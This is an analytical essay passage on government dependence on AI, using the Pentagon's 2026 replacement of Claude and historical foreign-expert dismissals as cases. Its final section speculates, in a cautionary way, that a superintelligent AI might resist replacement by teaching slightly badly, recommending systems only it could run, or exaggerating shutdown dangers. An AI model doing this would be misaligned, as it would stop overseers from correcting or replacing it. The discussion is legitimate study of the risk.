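In 2026 the United States Department of Defense stopped using AI models from one of its main suppliers, the American company Anthropic. The department had used Anthropic's model, Claude, to analyse intelligence through Maven, a data system run by the contractor Palantir. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. In February the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

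According to iNews24 (2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*), the department planned to remove Claude by the end of August but missed the deadline because Claude was part of so many systems. On 10 September the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that the move was about 90 per cent complete and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October the BBC found that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools (Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). The replacement took between seven and eight months.

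The department had other suppliers. Its internal AI portal already offered Google's Gemini, and on 31 August it added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because any company might fall behind its rivals.

Officials and contractors say the change did little harm. Michael claimed that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the switch had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Both men had reason to say so, since Michael was defending the policy and Palantir depends on military contracts.

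An official who spoke anonymously to Vincent was less satisfied with the department's AI. The official said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude, but blamed the restrictions on those systems, where users could not build AI agents or connect the AI to their email. So the comparison does not show that the new models were worse than Claude.

Anthropic could not make the government keep it as a supplier. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court sided with the Pentagon in September. In this respect the Pentagon was much like a Meiji ministry that let one foreigner's contract lapse and hired another.

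It did not become less dependent on AI. While removing Claude, it gave its staff access to more models, and one official refused to look at any work that staff had not run through AI at least once. Leaving one AI company while still using others is like replacing a British railway engineer with a German one. Ending the dependence would mean working without AI, as a railway would have to run with local staff.

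With superintelligent AI, even changing suppliers could be difficult. The Pentagon had a choice of several companies whose models were about equally good. If one company or country had the only superintelligent AI, its customers would have no comparable alternative, much like China when it wanted modern weapons in 1960. Rival systems might also fail together if they relied on the same infrastructure.

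### Whether a government could refuse

In Japan and China, governments could dismiss foreign experts without giving up the activity for long. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that competition would gradually make this impossible with AI. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Firms that let AI guide their decisions outpace firms that do not, so the others have to follow.
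2. Business then moves too fast for people to supervise, and firms need still more AI to keep up. Hendrycks and colleagues call this self-reinforcing dependence.
3. Essential services come to rely on AI, while people lose the skills to run them.
4. Switching the AI off would by then cut off people's livelihoods, so nobody dares to do it.

This can happen without anyone planning it, because each decision saves time or money and looks sensible at the time. Governments face the same pressure in defence, because a country that removed AI from its armed forces might lose to one that kept it.

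Kulveit and colleagues describe similar pressure on firms and states. They add that most governments now depend on taxes from people's work, which gives them a reason to keep their citizens educated and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work, governments would depend on taxes from AI profits instead. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue and have less need to please their citizens.

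The Chinese customs service makes this part of the argument more believable, because the officials and creditors who relied on its revenue had little reason to replace its foreign managers. If a government paid pensions out of taxes on AI companies, its finance ministry and its pensioners might defend the AI for the same reason. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution could have this effect, since it solves an economic problem by making people more dependent on the state.

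The argument is less convincing about how complete the pressure would be. Hendrycks and colleagues describe each step in general terms and measure none of them. Some important activities also face little competition. A hospital that kept doctors in charge of surgery might have higher costs, but a government could require every hospital to do so. A country would find it much harder to impose such a rule on its army, because it cannot impose it on its rivals.

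Delegation does not have to leave a government helpless. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can delegate a great deal and still keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. But these powers matter only if people could really use them. For example, a law that lets a minister switch off the AI running the power grid is of little use if nobody else can run the grid.

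### Losses and motives

Japan could wait two years for its engineers to repair the Yawata furnace because it could import steel in the meantime. The Pentagon lost little when it dropped Claude because it had other models. Neither case is evidence of what would happen if a country stopped using AI altogether after relying on it for a generation.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare such a shutdown to switching off the power grid. The comparison is reasonable for a sudden and complete shutdown, but less convincing for a gradual one, in which a government restored human control of one service at a time and kept the AI running elsewhere. Meiji Japan replaced its foreign experts gradually, keeping the locomotive engineers long after it had let the surveyors go. A gradual withdrawal could keep the losses small, but the AI would have to stay available and reliable for years while people prepared to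 replace it.

Leaders would also have much less financial reason to replace a superintelligent AI. A Meiji ministry could hire ten Japanese graduates for what it paid one foreign engineer, so every replacement saved money. A ministry that replaced its AI with people would probably pay more for slower work. Kulveit and colleagues note that a human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI for the price of the computing power.

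National pride could still motivate countries to end their dependence, especially if they had to rent their AI from abroad. This motive would be weaker in the United States or China, where the AI would be domestic. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic because it objected to a supplier limiting what it could do. But it did not object to AI itself, so finding other suppliers was enough.

### Resistance to dependence

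In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues leave out how people would react. In these accounts, every effect of AI reinforces the next, and society slides into dependence with almost no opposition. Jedlička thinks this is unlikely because rapid technological change has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to demand rules on AI.

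Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, because their laws and institutions differ. The European Union, for example, regulates AI more strictly than the United States does. And if enough people believe that AI will soon surpass them, they may restrict it before it does.

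This is a good objection to the idea that dependence is inevitable. It also points to a motive for independence that does not come from governments. If some countries adopted AI slowly, they might still have experienced engineers and doctors who could train people elsewhere. A country that wanted to do without AI would then have another source of knowledge, as Japan and China did.

But resistance might not end the dependence. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Jedlička also does not rule out disempowerment, which might continue for a long time before anything interrupted it. Opponents would also face what Jedlička calls "AI-loyalists", people who had come to depend on AI for their jobs, profits or companionship.

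Resistance would do the most good early, while people still had the skills to manage without AI. If a movement persuaded a government to give up AI after those skills were gone, it could cause the damage that Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

### Ways in which AI could be easier to replace

Unlike any foreign expert, AI can explain a subject to anyone, in any language, at any hour and at little cost. Satsuma waited a year for a Dutch translation of its English book on cotton spinning, and China spent years recovering from its decision to neglect English. With AI, a country could avoid both delays. Better teaching would raise *v* in the catch-up formula.

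Whether people learn from the AI depends on how they use it. The study of students and GPT-4 also tested a version that gave hints but not answers. According to Park and colleagues, students who used it did not do worse on the later examination. But those with unrestricted access delegated nearly all the problem-solving to the AI. The AI could evidently teach better, but many people preferred to have it do the work for them. Employers who wanted quick results would probably prefer that too.

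A second advantage is that an AI has no home country in the way a Soviet engineer did. Moscow could call its experts home, but a country with a copy of an AI on its own computers could keep using it whatever the company that made it or that company's government decided. Jedlička notes that some companies, such as Meta and DeepSeek, have released models that anyone can download.

Most customers do not own a copy of the AI, however. They use it through a company's computers, and the company's home government can order it to stop providing access. Countries that import their chips could lose that supply too. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to restrict exports of advanced chips and to add features that reveal where each one is. They also expect rival powers to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, by cyberattack or even by attacking data centres. A country could therefore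 lose its AI as suddenly as China lost its experts, for reasons unrelated to anything it did. A downloaded copy would protect it for a while, but the copy would fall behind newer models and the chips would eventually wear out.

An AI that never left would create a different problem, because people would have less pressure to learn to work without it. China turned down two Soviet offers to withdraw the experts, and it probably preferred their help to learning faster without them. Similarly, in simulations by Park and colleagues, people kept the least capability when the AI never failed. Planned interruptions could supply the pressure to learn. US aviation regulators already recommend that airline pilots fly by hand when the workload is low.

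AI could also help people do without it, if they asked. It could write manuals for everything it ran, train operators, and design equipment simple enough for them to repair. Edmund Morel gave Japan this kind of help when he urged the founding of an engineering school. A superintelligent AI could presumably help much more effectively than Morel, and in every industry at once.

People would then have to judge whether the AI's help was any good. If the AI wrote the manual, trained the operators and set their examination, the same mistake might appear in all three and go unnoticed. But people could test the result without understanding the AI. They could disconnect the AI from one town's water supply for a week, keeping it on standby, and see whether the operators managed. The test would be fairly cheap and much more informative than the AI's assurances.

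### Whether an AI would want to stay

None of the foreign experts in Japan or China seriously tried to keep a post against the government's will. A superintelligent AI might, even without human feelings about its job. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that an AI could find it useful to keep running because it could not finish its task if someone switched it off. More resources and more freedom to act could also help it finish the task.

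They also stress that this argument depends on the AI's goals and on the limits people place on it, so a capable AI would not necessarily resist being switched off. An AI whose goal was to train its own replacements would have a reason to leave once it had finished. It is uncertain whether developers could reliably give a superintelligent AI such a goal.

If an AI wanted to stay, it could probably make itself hard to replace by teaching slightly badly, recommending systems that only it could run, or exaggerating the danger of a shutdown. A British engineer who wanted to keep his job could have tried the same things, but Japanese officials could compare him with a German or an American. The only expert that knew as much as a superintelligent AI might be another AI, which might also want to stay.

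The AI might also stay because people wanted to keep it, even if it wanted nothing itself. The foreign managers of the Chinese customs service stayed because China's creditors wanted to keep them. Companies that sold a superintelligent AI would have far more customers than China had creditors, and many of those customers would be voters.
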